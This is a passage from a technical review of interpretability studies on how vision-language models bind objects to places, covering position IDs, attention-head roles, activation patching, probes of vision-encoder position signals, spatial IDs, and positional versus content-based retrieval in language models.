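In the first condition, the orange triangle is on the right in the second image, so an ID retrieval head retrieves place 1 for it. When the researchers copy this output into the original run, it wrongly indicates that the caption covered the right-hand object. The ID selection heads should then choose the left-hand object, so the model should repeat "orange".

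The second condition uses the same two images but replaces a head's output at the last token. In the second image, the missing purple triangle is on the left, so an ID selection head selects place 0. The orange triangle is at place 0 in the original image, so copying this head's output should again make the model answer "orange". Replacing a feature retrieval head's output should have no effect, because that output is "purple" in both runs. In the third condition, the places stay the same and only the missing object's colour changes, so replacing the ID selection heads' outputs should have no effect, but replacing a feature retrieval head's output should move the answer towards "pink".

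Swapping the triangles also tests whether a model completes captions by elimination alone. The swapped image has the same colours and shapes as the original, and the caption is the same. If the model only eliminated "orange" from the colours in the image, it would compute the same thing in both runs, and copying activations between them would change nothing. An effect in the first two conditions shows that the model uses the objects' places, though it might also use elimination.

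The logit-based score introduced earlier, called the *causal mediation score*, measures the effect of each replacement:

s = (M(c*)[a*] − M(c*)[a]) − (M(c)[a*] − M(c)[a])

Here M(c)[a] is the logit that the model M gives to answer a in the original run c, c* is the same run with the replaced activation, and a* is the predicted answer. Take a = "purple" and a* = "orange", with the following invented logits:

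| | Orange | Purple | Orange minus purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 5.0 | 9.0 | −4.0 |
| After the replacement | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |

The score is −1.0 − (−4.0) = 3.0. The replacement moved the model towards "orange", but "purple" still has the higher logit, so the answer did not change. The score would also be 3.0 if the logit for "orange" stayed at 5.0 and the logit for "purple" fell to 6.0. A positive score can therefore mean that a head raises the logit for the predicted answer or only that it lowers the logit for the original answer.

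Assouel and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 samples per condition and found the three groups in the expected order in Qwen2-VL. Individual heads often had small effects, especially in the first step. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the highest scores were about 0.16 for ID retrieval, 1.2 for ID selection and 3.5 for feature retrieval. A head that changes the gap between two logits by 0.16 will rarely change an answer. The effect may be small because several heads retrieve the same ID, so when one is replaced, the others still supply the original place. Editing many heads at once had much larger effects, including on rendered animals and photographs.

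The reproduction also found the three groups in this order in most models, but the groups' layers overlapped in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision. It used only one sample per patching condition, so it is better evidence for the overall order than for the role of any particular head.

### Swapping the keys of two objects

If feature retrieval heads search by place, changing the place that an object's keys represent should make the heads read from the wrong object. In the first version, Assouel and colleagues tested this on images of four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, each with its own colour and shape. The model had to complete a sentence such as "In this image, the color of the square is".

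For each layer and each pair of places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys of the objects at those places over many images:

D = mean[x_B − x_A],

where x_A and x_B are the average keys over the four image tokens of each object. As with Feng and Steinhardt's mean-difference vectors, the colours and shapes should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two position IDs. The researchers then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B.

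Suppose the square at A is red and the circle at B is blue. In the middle layers, the model finds the square and passes its place to the last token. The later heads then attend to keys that match place A. The edit makes the circle's keys match A but leaves the features in the keys and the colours in the values unchanged, so the model should answer "blue". If the later heads matched keys by shape instead of place, they would still attend to the red square.

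When the researchers edited layers 21 to 28 of Qwen2-VL, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. Editing only the layers before 21 was far less effective, which fits the claim that the feature retrieval heads are in the later layers. Editing all the layers was also far less effective, even though that includes layers 21 to 28. This might be because changing the earlier keys interferes with finding the square, so the model no longer passes place A to the last token.

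They also swapped the IDs in the values of the image tokens. In layers 5 to 15, this significantly affected the colour the model named. Both interventions fit the proposal that heads in the early and middle layers deliver an object's place to the text, and heads in the later layers use that place to find the object. Editing the values would then change which place is delivered, and editing the keys would change where the later heads attend.

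The conference version repeated the key swap on six models. Assouel and colleagues edited the layers containing the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads, and they report that it was highly effective in every model. But they doubled the size of the edit. Ignoring the part that represents features, the keys of an object with ID d₀ become

d₀ + 2(d₁ − d₀) = 2d₁ − d₀,

which lies as far beyond the other object's ID, d₁, as d₁ lies from d₀. This is a stronger push than a true exchange, which would turn d₀ into d₁. It can still show that the heads respond to this direction in the keys, but the single-sized edit in the first version is a closer test of whether the IDs add to the features as separate vectors.

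The reproduction did not get similar results in this experiment. The LLaVA models stopped before naming a colour, so the reproduction added "Answer:" to the prompt, but the edits still worked less well than in the original. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, estimating the heads' scores from 36 samples instead of one did not help. The blog suggests that the outcome may depend on the prompt and on how one decides which tokens belong to an object. Because the reproduction repeated the conference version, it does not contradict the 93% to 99% that the first version reports for Qwen2-VL, but it leaves the claim about six models in doubt.

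### Relative and absolute places

A position ID could represent a fixed location, such as the centre of the image, or a location relative to the other objects, such as the lower right of the group. To distinguish these, Assouel and colleagues placed 2 × 2 groups of objects in the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid. Every group includes the central cell, so the object there keeps the same absolute location while its relative location changes. For example, it is at the lower right of the group in the upper left corner, but at the upper left of the group in the lower right corner.

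In the Qwen models, RSA at the last token clearly supported the relative-place hypothesis over the alternative. In Qwen2-VL, the representations of the central object clustered by the group it belonged to. The difference between the two hypotheses was smaller in the LLaVA models. Assouel and colleagues suggest this could be due to those models' different position embeddings or their much smaller training set. Idefics2-8B, from a third family, resembled the Qwen models.

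They also tested the two hypotheses with an intervention. In the first image, the caption leaves out the object in the centre of the grid, which is also at the lower right of its group. In the second image, the group is in another corner, and the caption leaves out both the object in the centre of the grid and the one at the lower right of the group. They copied the outputs of the ID selection heads at the last token from the first run into the second. If the copied ID meant "centre of the grid", the model should name the central object, and if it meant "lower right of the group", it should name the other one.

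This task is a good test because both objects are valid completions of the caption, so the copied ID can determine which one the model names. The results agreed with the RSA. The Qwen models showed a preference for relative places, while the pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models. The reproduction found the same results, but it tried several numbers of heads for each model and kept the best result.

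An object's relative place in these images could also be interpreted as its position in reading order. The lower right object in a group of four is also the last when reading left to right and top to bottom, wherever the group is. A model that numbered the objects from one to four would therefore produce the same results as one that represented their arrangement. Testing four objects in a row would help to separate these explanations, since the last object would still be fourth in reading order but would not be at the lower right of a square.

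Independent evidence suggests that order matters. In the first version, Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list the four objects in an image. It listed them in reading order for every 2 × 2 grid they tried, but only tended to do so when the objects were placed at random. They also swapped the keys of the object the model would have named first and another object, which gave the other object the first one's ID. The model then started with the other object every time. One of the ID retrieval heads also attended to the next object in reading order instead of the object the caption was describing.

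Order could also simplify the selection step. The ID selection heads attend mostly to the description of the previous object, which doesn't identify all the earlier ones. If a caption names objects in reading order and leaves out the last, the model only has to move on to the next place. But if the caption leaves out the first, the model needs some record of which places have been covered. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues found signs of both moving on and keeping a record in Molmo-7B, a VLM trained to write the coordinates of objects as it counts them. While the model was writing the coordinates of one object, they replaced its attention map with the map for an object later in its usual order. The model then continued from the later object, skipping those in between. When they substituted the map for an earlier object, the model returned to where it had been and continued, rather than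 counting again from the earlier object.

### Using the same IDs in other tasks

If position IDs are a general way of referring to objects, IDs taken from one task should work in another. Assouel and colleagues tested this with questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly above" a named object. To answer, the model has to find the named object, find the position above it, and read the colour there, rather than identify an object missing from a caption.

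The researchers computed the average output of the ID selection heads in the scene description task for each place the missing object could be. Then they asked the spatial question and added twice the average for the correct answer's place to the outputs of the 100 highest-scoring ID selection heads. Accuracy improved in five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision, already answered almost every question correctly, so they had little room to improve.

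The result is good evidence that the later heads use a position ID in the same way in both tasks. It is weaker evidence of how the models normally answer spatial questions, because the intervention does the hardest step for them by supplying the right place. This would help even a model that couldn't work out what "above" refers to. A useful further test would be to add the ID of a wrong place. The model should then name the colour of the object there, even for questions it would otherwise answer correctly. The reproduction found similar improvements except in the LLaVA models.

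The last of these experiments removes attention heads, by setting their outputs to zero, instead of editing what they represent. Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B images containing three to eight coloured shapes and asked it to list the objects and then give the total. They ranked the model's 2,560 heads by their highest score across the three patching conditions. Removing the 250 highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas accuracy was still close to 70% after they removed the 500 lowest-ranked heads.

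They conclude that the position ID mechanism is important for counting. However, the drop to 0% is hard to interpret as a failure to keep track of objects. There are six possible totals, so a model that could no longer count but guessed a plausible total would be right about one time in six. A score of zero suggests that the model made a systematic error or stopped producing usable answers, which could happen if removing almost a tenth of its heads damaged it more generally. The highest-ranked heads strongly affect which colour the model names, so they may also be necessary for listing objects at all.

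The comparison with the lowest-ranked heads doesn't settle this, because those heads were ranked lowest for having the least effect on the answer. A stricter control would be to remove 250 random heads from the same layers, or to test whether the model can still answer questions about text without the highest-ranked heads. In the reproduction, removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked heads had similar effects on accuracy, possibly because its ranking was unreliable. The counting experiment is therefore weaker evidence for position IDs than the swaps and transfers, where the position-ID hypothesis predicts a particular answer.

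### Built-in position embeddings

Transformers need to represent where each token is, so their designers build position information into them. The position IDs seen in the experiments may just be this built-in information, rather than something the models learned for binding. Assouel and colleagues discuss the question and leave part of it open.

Position information can enter a VLM through the vision encoder's position embeddings and through the language model's rotary embeddings. In the conference version, the researchers edited the keys before the rotary embeddings rotated them, which rules out the rotary embeddings as the explanation for the key swap's effect. But, like the rotary test in the Shapes task, this does not rule out position information that the image tokens already carry from the vision encoder.

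This is a serious alternative because the researchers estimated the IDs from the average difference between objects in two places. Like the mean-difference vectors in the Shapes task, that average would also capture the encoder's position information, so the edit could work without a separate index. The edit also adds the same vector to all four tokens of an object, so it does not test whether those tokens share one ID or each keep their own position.

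*Objects as Addresses* (2026) shows how far such information can go in vision encoders alone. Its authors took a head in DINOv2 that distinguishes objects of the same kind, and averaged the keys at each patch position over many images. They then described the average key at row r and column c with a simple function:

k̄(r, c) ≈ b₀ + r·b₁ + c·b₂ + r²·b₃ + c²·b₄ + rc·b₅

Each b is a fixed vector. This function captured 91% of the variation in the average keys across positions, compared with 67% for a version without the squared and product terms. With these terms, a query can favour a region in the middle of the image, whereas in the linear version it can only favour one side. Patches of the same object tended to attend to a common region, and changing the part of the query that interacts with this pattern redirected the head towards another object.

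So a head can select an object using only the position information in the keys, if the query specifies the right region. The model still has to learn to produce that query. This supports Assouel and colleagues' argument that position embeddings alone don't explain how the three groups of heads work. An embedding can indicate that a patch is on the left, but it can't match the words "orange triangle" to that patch, work out that the caption leaves out the object on the right, or retrieve that object's colour.

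The IDs' tendency to encode relative places is further evidence that they are more than a copy of the built-in position embeddings. The central cell of the grid has the same position embedding whichever group surrounds it, so if the ID changes with the group, some part of the model must have combined the positions of several objects. The argument is strong for the Qwen models but weaker for the LLaVA models, where the evidence for relative coding is less clear.

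Research on video suggests that the same three steps can work with an index other than place. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) studied four models that process sound as well as images. Each video shows four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, and each animal says the name of a country. To complete "Japan is said by the", a model has to find when "Japan" was said, determine where the speaker was, and identify the animal there. At the word "Japan", the activations mainly represented the order of the utterances. At the last token, they represented the speaker's place and then, in the deepest layers, the animal.

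The models did poorly on this task without help, so Jung and colleagues began the prompt with the other three countries and the animal that said each one. This leaves only one animal, so the models could find the correct answer by elimination. But when they swapped the times of two utterances in the second video and copied the activations at the word "Japan", the answer moved towards the other speaker, even though the list of animals was the same. Position embeddings may supply both the time and the place, but the model must have learned to convert one into the other.

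Assouel and colleagues don't determine why training produces these mechanisms. They suggest that separating keys from values may encourage them, because it lets a model search by one property and retrieve another, and that the training data may also contribute. Their experiments also don't establish which part of the model computes the IDs. The heads they identified are in the language model, but Cui and colleagues trace most of the position signal to the vision encoder.

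## Three objects in a row: does the position signal come from the vision encoder or the language model?

Cui and colleagues designed scenes of three objects to test whether the vision encoder supplies an object's place or the language model works it out from the image tokens. They call the representation of an object's place in a row or column *ordering information*, and it serves as a position ID. In most of the models they tested, this information comes mainly from the vision encoder, but the language model can form a weaker version when the encoder's is missing.

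### The three settings

All three synthetic settings use an evenly spaced row or column of three items, and the question asks for a neighbour of the middle one.

| Setting | Possible items | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Squares in red, green, blue, black, brown or grey | The colour of the square to the left of the green square |
| Shapes | Red square, green circle, blue triangle, black star, brown cross, grey heart | The colour of the shape above the green circle |
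| Objects | Pictures of an orange, apple, pot, bell, hat, rose, key or bomb | The object to the right of the hat |

These settings require a model to bind each item to its place, but they don't test whether it binds colour to shape, because the squares all have the same shape and the Shapes setting uses fixed colour-shape pairs.

The named item is also always in the middle, so the model doesn't have to locate it. When asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one, a model could ignore the word "green" and always be right by giving the colour of the leftmost square. The experiments therefore reveal more about how a model retrieves the colour at a given position than about how it locates an object by its colour.

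Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B answer 96% to 100% of the questions correctly in every setting. Pixtral-12B answers 55% correctly on Squares and Shapes and 63% on Objects. Its accuracy on Shapes is 25% for the item on the left and 57% to 69% for the other directions.

### From place to colour at the last token

To find out when the last token receives the place and when it receives the colour, Cui and colleagues ran the interchange intervention with the answers "red", "blue" and "black" one layer at a time. "Red" is the correct answer for the original image, "blue" is the square on the other side of that image, and "black" is the answer to the counterfactual question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the outcome depended on the layer:

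| Layer copied | Answer | What the copied vector supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20 to 22 | Blue | The place on the right, which the model looks up in the original image |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The colour itself |

The same sequence appeared in all five models and all settings. The model selected the place in layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Assouel and colleagues found the same order for captions in Qwen2-VL-7B, at similar layers. Since the tasks and methods differ, this agreement is good evidence that the model selects a place first and then retrieves the colour.

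However, the copied vector might represent the direction "right" instead of the third place. This task can't distinguish the two, because the named square is always in the middle. A row of four squares could. Suppose the original question asked for the square to the right of the first, and the counterfactual question for the square to the right of the third. Copying a place would change the model's answer to the fourth square, whereas copying a direction would leave it as the second. Captions contain no direction words, so the agreement with Assouel and colleagues' results suggests that the vector represents a place, but doesn't settle the question for this task.

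### Position in the background

The last token must get its position information from the image tokens. Cui and colleagues trained position probes only on tokens that cover objects, then applied them to every token in the image. In a row of squares, the probes labelled the background above and below the left-hand square as "left" and followed the same pattern for the other squares, dividing the image into vertical strips. At layer 10 of Gemma's vision encoder, the probes gave the correct label an average probability of 0.98 on a square, 0.76 on the background in the same column, and 0.23 elsewhere. The figures for Qwen2-VL-7B were almost the same.

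The simpler explanation for the strips is that the background tokens contain their own coordinates rather than information about the nearby object. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position embedding to every patch at the input, and the strips are already there at layer 0. Attention hasn't yet moved anything between patches at that point, so a background token can't contain information about a square. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds position only through rotary embeddings inside attention. Its probes were at chance at layer 0, and the strips formed over the next five to ten layers.

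The results for diagonal rows also fit this explanation. When the squares run from the top left to the bottom right, the strips run at right angles to that line, through tokens whose row and column numbers have the same sum. The direction of the strips therefore depends on how the objects are arranged. If each token carries both a row and a column coordinate, the probe learns whichever combination of the two separates the training objects, and it gives the same label to every token with the same value of that combination.

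The later layers of Gemma's and Qwen2-VL-7B's vision encoders must represent where a square is relative to the others, as well as its absolute coordinates. Cui and colleagues trained a single probe on their two shifted rows, which share one location, the last place in one row and the first in the other. A probe that used only absolute location would have to give the shared location the same label in both rows, so it could be right in at most five cases out of six, or 83%. Gemma's probe scored 81% at layer 0, close to that limit, and over 99% by layer 10. Qwen2-VL-7B's probe also passed 99% by layer 10.

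When Cui and colleagues trained the probe on one row and tested it on the other, it never scored above 10% for Gemma or 60% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Within a single row, absolute and relative position always correspond, and the probe relied at least partly on absolute position, which does not transfer to the other row. So both encoders represent both kinds of position.

### Swapping objects and swapping strips

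To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues paired an image of red, green and blue squares, in that order, with a counterfactual image in the order blue, green, red. They replaced the red square's tokens on the left of the original image with those from the right of the counterfactual image, and did the same for blue, with the sides reversed. The colours keep their places in the token sequence, but each outer square's tokens now carry the encoder's signal for the opposite side. If the language model relies on that signal, it should answer "blue" when asked for the square to the left of the green one.

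Replacing the whole strips switched the answer to "blue", but replacing only the tokens that cover the squares had no reliable effect at any layer. The strip swap worked on the image tokens as they enter the language model, and on the residual stream up to about layer 23 of Qwen2-VL-7B. By then the last token already contains the colour, so later changes to the image tokens no longer affect the answer.

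The strip result also complements the rotary test in the Shapes task, where moving the image tokens in the sequence did not change the answers. In both experiments, the answer depended on the information in the vectors rather than on their position in the sequence.

The contrast between swapping objects and swapping strips is harder to interpret. In Qwen2-VL, swapping the squares replaces 8 of the 144 image tokens. Strips are four tokens wide, so swapping them replaces 96 if they run the full height of the image. The larger swap might work because the background itself carries position information, or because the smaller swap leaves the model with contradictory signals, a "right-hand" square surrounded by "left-hand" background. Swapping only the background would show how much effect it has alone. Object tokens may still matter despite the failure of the smaller swap, since Assouel and colleagues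 changed answers by editing only the keys of those tokens.

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Grounding Isn't Knowing*, 2026) provide separate evidence that information about an object's position exists outside the object's own tokens. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B how two objects in a photograph were arranged (left, right, in front or behind) and replaced one object's tokens with an average image token. The model's success at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the arrangement fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Extending the replaced area by one token on every side reduced accuracy on the arrangement to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when the same number of random tokens was replaced.

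So the tokens around the object matter more than random ones, as Cui and colleagues' results would suggest. But the other object was still visible, and its location alone can reveal the answer, because if one of two objects in a photograph is on the right, the other is probably on the left. Liu and colleagues also report small losses for two LLaVA-1.5 models, but those models started at 25% and 40% accuracy with four options, so they had little accuracy to lose.

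### Exceptions among the models

The strip swap had different effects in other models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the image tokens at the input had no effect, but replacing the residual stream worked from layer 1 onwards. This model's encoder also feeds intermediate features into the language model's early layers, which would restore the original signal after the input swap. The position signal still comes from the encoder, but the input tokens are not its only route into the language model.

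Pixtral-12B is an exception. Neither its image tokens nor the first seven layers of its language model contained a signal that a strip swap could transfer. The answer switched only when Cui and colleagues swapped strips in layers 8 to 17, and even there the effect was weak for most vertical arrangements. They conclude that Pixtral's language model computes the order itself, and suggest this could explain its low accuracy. The evidence is weaker than for the other models because it comes from 50 pairs, and Pixtral scores little more than the 50% possible by elimination, so it will have got some of those pairs right by luck.

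Gemma-3-4B is an exception for columns of squares. Swapping strips in the encoder's output changed its answers for rows but not for columns. Its language model seems to strengthen the signal for the order of vertically arranged objects in the middle layers. The claim that the position signal comes from the encoder therefore holds in most cases, and the balance between encoder and language model varies even within a single model.

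### Removing the encoder's signal

To see what the language model can do alone, Cui and colleagues tried to remove the order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
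|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

The large drops in the first three models confirm that they normally depend on the encoder's signal. Cui and colleagues also infer that the language model compensates, because all but one of the results stay above 33.3%. But four of the twelve results are below the 50% possible by elimination. We would also expect a model to score 60%, as Qwen2-VL-7B does on Squares, if it knew the right place one time in five and otherwise guessed between the two outer squares. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the language model compensates.

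The replacement may also add false information. All three squares come from the centre of an image, so each carries the signal for "centre", which is wrong for the outer two. Qwen2-VL-2B's 19% on Objects is worse than guessing among the three items, which suggests that the replacement sometimes pushes the model towards wrong answers. The replacement may also remove too little position information. Background tokens from an empty image contain no information about the order of the squares, but they should still carry their own coordinates, especially in Gemma, where the position embeddings are part of the input.

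The researchers found better evidence for a backup by repeating the swap after the removal, this time replacing only the tokens that cover the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this switched the answer in layers 11 to 20, but not in earlier or later layers. The squares enter the language model without the encoder's ordering signal, so the language model must have added their order to these tokens by layer 11. After layer 20, the text tokens presumably already contain the order. The equivalent layers are 12 to 23 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 8 to 17 in Pixtral. Pixtral's strip swap worked in the same layers without any removal, which is the main reason to think that Pixtral relies on the language model for the order even when the encoder's signal is intact.

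The researchers could use only pairs that the impaired model still answered correctly, so some of these results come from far fewer than 100 pairs, such as the 18 to 46 in the diagonal version. This also means they studied the models that remained usable only on questions where those models compensated successfully, so the results provide little evidence of how often the models compensate.

The language model's backup represents place differently from the encoder. Cui and colleagues made mirrored pairs of shifted rows in which a change of absolute place predicts one colour and a change of order predicts another. When they swapped the encoder's output, the model gave substantial probability to both colours. When they swapped the order that the language model had formed, the model gave nearly all the probability to the colour predicted by order. Text-only models also use order to keep track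 of entities, and Cui and colleagues see the backup as the same kind of process applied to image tokens.

None of this measures how much the backup contributes when the encoder's signal is intact. It probably contributes little in Qwen2-VL-7B, since swapping only the object tokens has little effect under that condition. But Liu and colleagues found a sign that object tokens matter in ordinary use. Replacing an object's tokens at the input barely affected accuracy on their relation questions, but accuracy fell much further when they blocked the text tokens from attending to those positions in every layer. Perhaps the language model fills the replaced tokens with information from their surroundings, and the text tokens get it from there. That would resemble what Cui and colleagues observed after removing the encoder's signal.

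### Place information in the words of the question

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced the position signal from the image tokens into the text. They hypothesize that when a question mentions a dog, the model adds a vector encoding the dog's location, which they call a *spatial ID*, to the activation at the word "dog". The model could then compare the locations of two objects by comparing the activations at their words.

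They began by asking whether one object was to the left or right of another, using photographs and their mirror images. The question is the same for both, but the correct answer is reversed. They copied activations from the mirrored run into the original one at a single layer and measured

belief shift = (p − p_swap) / (p − p_mirror),

where p is the probability of the correct answer for the original photograph, p_swap is the probability of that answer after the copy, and p_mirror its probability for the mirrored photograph. The result is 0 if the copy does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of mirroring the image.

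Copying all the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded in later ones. Copying all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Copying only the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. We would expect this if the location passes from the image tokens to the object words and then to the end of the prompt.

As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours in the image instead of mirroring it, and the belief shift became erratic, with values from about −20 to 20. This control is less useful than it seems because changing colours hardly affects whether an object is on the left. The difference p − p_mirror is therefore close to zero, and dividing by it produces large numbers whatever effect the copy has.

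To isolate the spatial IDs, the researchers placed pairs of rendered objects on a 4 × 4 grid over natural backgrounds, producing 86,400 images. For each object they took the activation at its word when it was in cell (i, j), subtracted the average over all cells, and then averaged over objects:

Δ(i, j) = meanₒ[φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o)]

Here φ(o; i, j) is the activation at the word for object o, and φ̄(o) is its average over the 16 cells. This is similar to a mean-difference vector, except that it compares each position with the average position. The IDs form an approximate grid in the middle layers when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction, and the activation for the word "left" is closer to the IDs from the left side.

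### Changing the spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues then edited object words in questions about photographs, adding the ID for one cell and subtracting the ID for its mirror image:

h ← h + Δ(i, j) − Δ(mirror of (i, j))

The IDs came from rendered objects but also worked on objects in photographs. An ID from the left or right of the grid made the matching answer, "left" or "right", more likely, whether or not it was correct. In LLaVA, changing only the horizontal part of the ID did not affect answers about above and below, and changing only the vertical part did not affect answers about left and right. These results are hard to explain as general damage to the activations.

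Across 11 models, the edit reversed the model's preference between the two answers a median of just under 65% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The effect was much weaker than in the Shapes task, where editing the objects' binding vectors reversed nearly every answer and random vectors changed none.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the edits were large. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to, and also subtracted the mirror-image ID, which pushes the activation further in the same horizontal direction. A vector that made the model choose at random would reverse half its preferences. The median for spatial IDs is above that, but in a separate comparison of four models, the two LLaVA models reached only 46% and 48%. The researchers also selected the layers where the IDs had the greatest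 effect and used the same layers for the random vectors, which favours the IDs. The graded effects of different locations are therefore better evidence than the overall rate.

### Where the spatial IDs come from

Kang and colleagues give a simple derivation of how spatial IDs could arise from the encoder's position information. Suppose that an image token is the sum of a content vector and a position vector,

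xₚ = sₚ + Pψ(p),

where ψ(p) describes the location p and P is a matrix that converts it into the model's activations. If a head at the word "dog" attends only to the dog's token, it copies a transformed version of this sum into the residual stream. Subtracting the average over locations cancels the content and leaves

Δ(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − ψ̄),

where M is a fixed matrix and ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the grid. The spatial ID is then a linear transformation of the position information, and the same transformation applies to every object.

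They tested this by fitting the IDs of three models to their position encodings. A transformation with three independent dimensions explained 85% to 90% of the variation. But they didn't test the fit on held-out locations, and for Qwen2.5-VL they built the position encodings from the sines and cosines used in rotary embeddings instead of measuring them in the encoder. Any representation that changes smoothly across the image should fit such functions fairly well. The result is therefore consistent with the IDs coming from the encoder, but it doesn't rule out that the language model computed a smooth map itself.

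A training experiment gives more direct support. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on synthetic scenes, changing only weights in the last six blocks of the vision encoder. In one version, they added a penalty when the spatial IDs in the language model differed from the correct ones. After 3,200 steps, this version answered 91% of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 85% without the penalty. The spatial IDs also moved closer to the correct ones, so changing the encoder alone can improve the position information that reaches the words.

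The two studies broadly agree on the source of the signal, but they appear to differ on how long the image tokens matter. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the image tokens stop influencing the answer after the middle layers, whereas Cui and colleagues could change the answer by swapping strips up to about layer 23 of 28. This difference probably comes from the questions used. Once the model has located the dog and the cat, it can answer "left" without returning to the image. To name the colour of the left-hand square, it has to select a place and then fetch the colour from the image tokens, so they matter for longer.

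Kang and colleagues also tested a question about colour, using pairs of images in which two objects stay in the same places but swap colours. They copied activations for individual words from the model's run on one image into its run on the other. Copying the activations for an object word, such as "backpack", had no effect in their example. Across 100 images, copying those for the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer much more than copying those for other words. They infer that the activations for a colour word come to encode where that colour appears, and that the model matches this location to the object's.

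If so, position would connect a colour to an object in text just as it connects a description to an object in an image. But exchanging the colours changes both the position of each colour and the object that has it. The activation at "red" might encode "backpack" instead of "left", and copying it would have the same effect. Mirroring the image would separate these explanations, because the backpack would still be red but on the other side. Copying only the activations at the colour words from that run should disrupt the answer if they encode positions, and have no effect if they encode objects.

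## Retrieval by position or by content: models trained on matched text and image tasks

A VLM could name the right colour by using the object's position, matching a feature named in the question, or following a pointer straight to the answer. In an ordinary run, all three methods produce the same word, so researchers need an intervention that makes their answers differ. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger developed one for text-only language models in *Mixing Mechanisms*, and Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used it in *Seeing to Generalize* to compare models before and after training on images.

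### Three routes, three answers

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to answer what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The correct answers are "tea" and "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues copy the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the copied vector represents:

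| Route | What the copied vector represents | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Content-based | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Direct pointer | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | | Tea |

Positional retrieval also uses content at first, because the model has to find Ann in the list to determine that she is second. The routes differ in what the model then uses at the last token to look up the answer.

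The model needs the direct pointer when the answer comes earlier in the text than the word the question mentions. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model cannot have stored "tea" at "Tim", because "tea" comes later and attention only runs backwards. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve that pointer when it processes the question, and follow it back to "Tim".

In the example, the model would also answer "pie" if the copied vector contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To tell these cases apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to a word that is not in the original text, such as "cod". Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the usual layer the vector held a pointer, which failed because "cod" was not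 in the original text.

### Longer lists and middle positions

The study tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each with two or three entities, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

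With 20 groups, the positional route largely determined the answer when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Answers that no route predicted tended to come from groups near the copied position, which suggests the model's representation of "tenth" overlaps with those of "ninth" and "eleventh". *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B and also found that it worked well at the ends of the list and poorly in the middle.

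When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, position became less reliable for groups in the middle of the list. Longer lists also make longer texts, so they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group text. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

Where position was weak, the model relied on content, the pointer or both, depending on where the requested word came in its group. For the sentence about John, it relied more on content when the question asked for the instrument, which comes last, and more on the pointer when it asked for the person, who comes first. It used both for the style of music. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also gives evidence for separate routes in the attention heads' matching step. It isolated one component of the queries and keys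 for order and another for content.

### Predicting the model's output

To test whether the three routes together explain the model's behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote them as a sum. If the copied vector points to group i_P by position, i_L by content and i_R by pointer, the score of the entity in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

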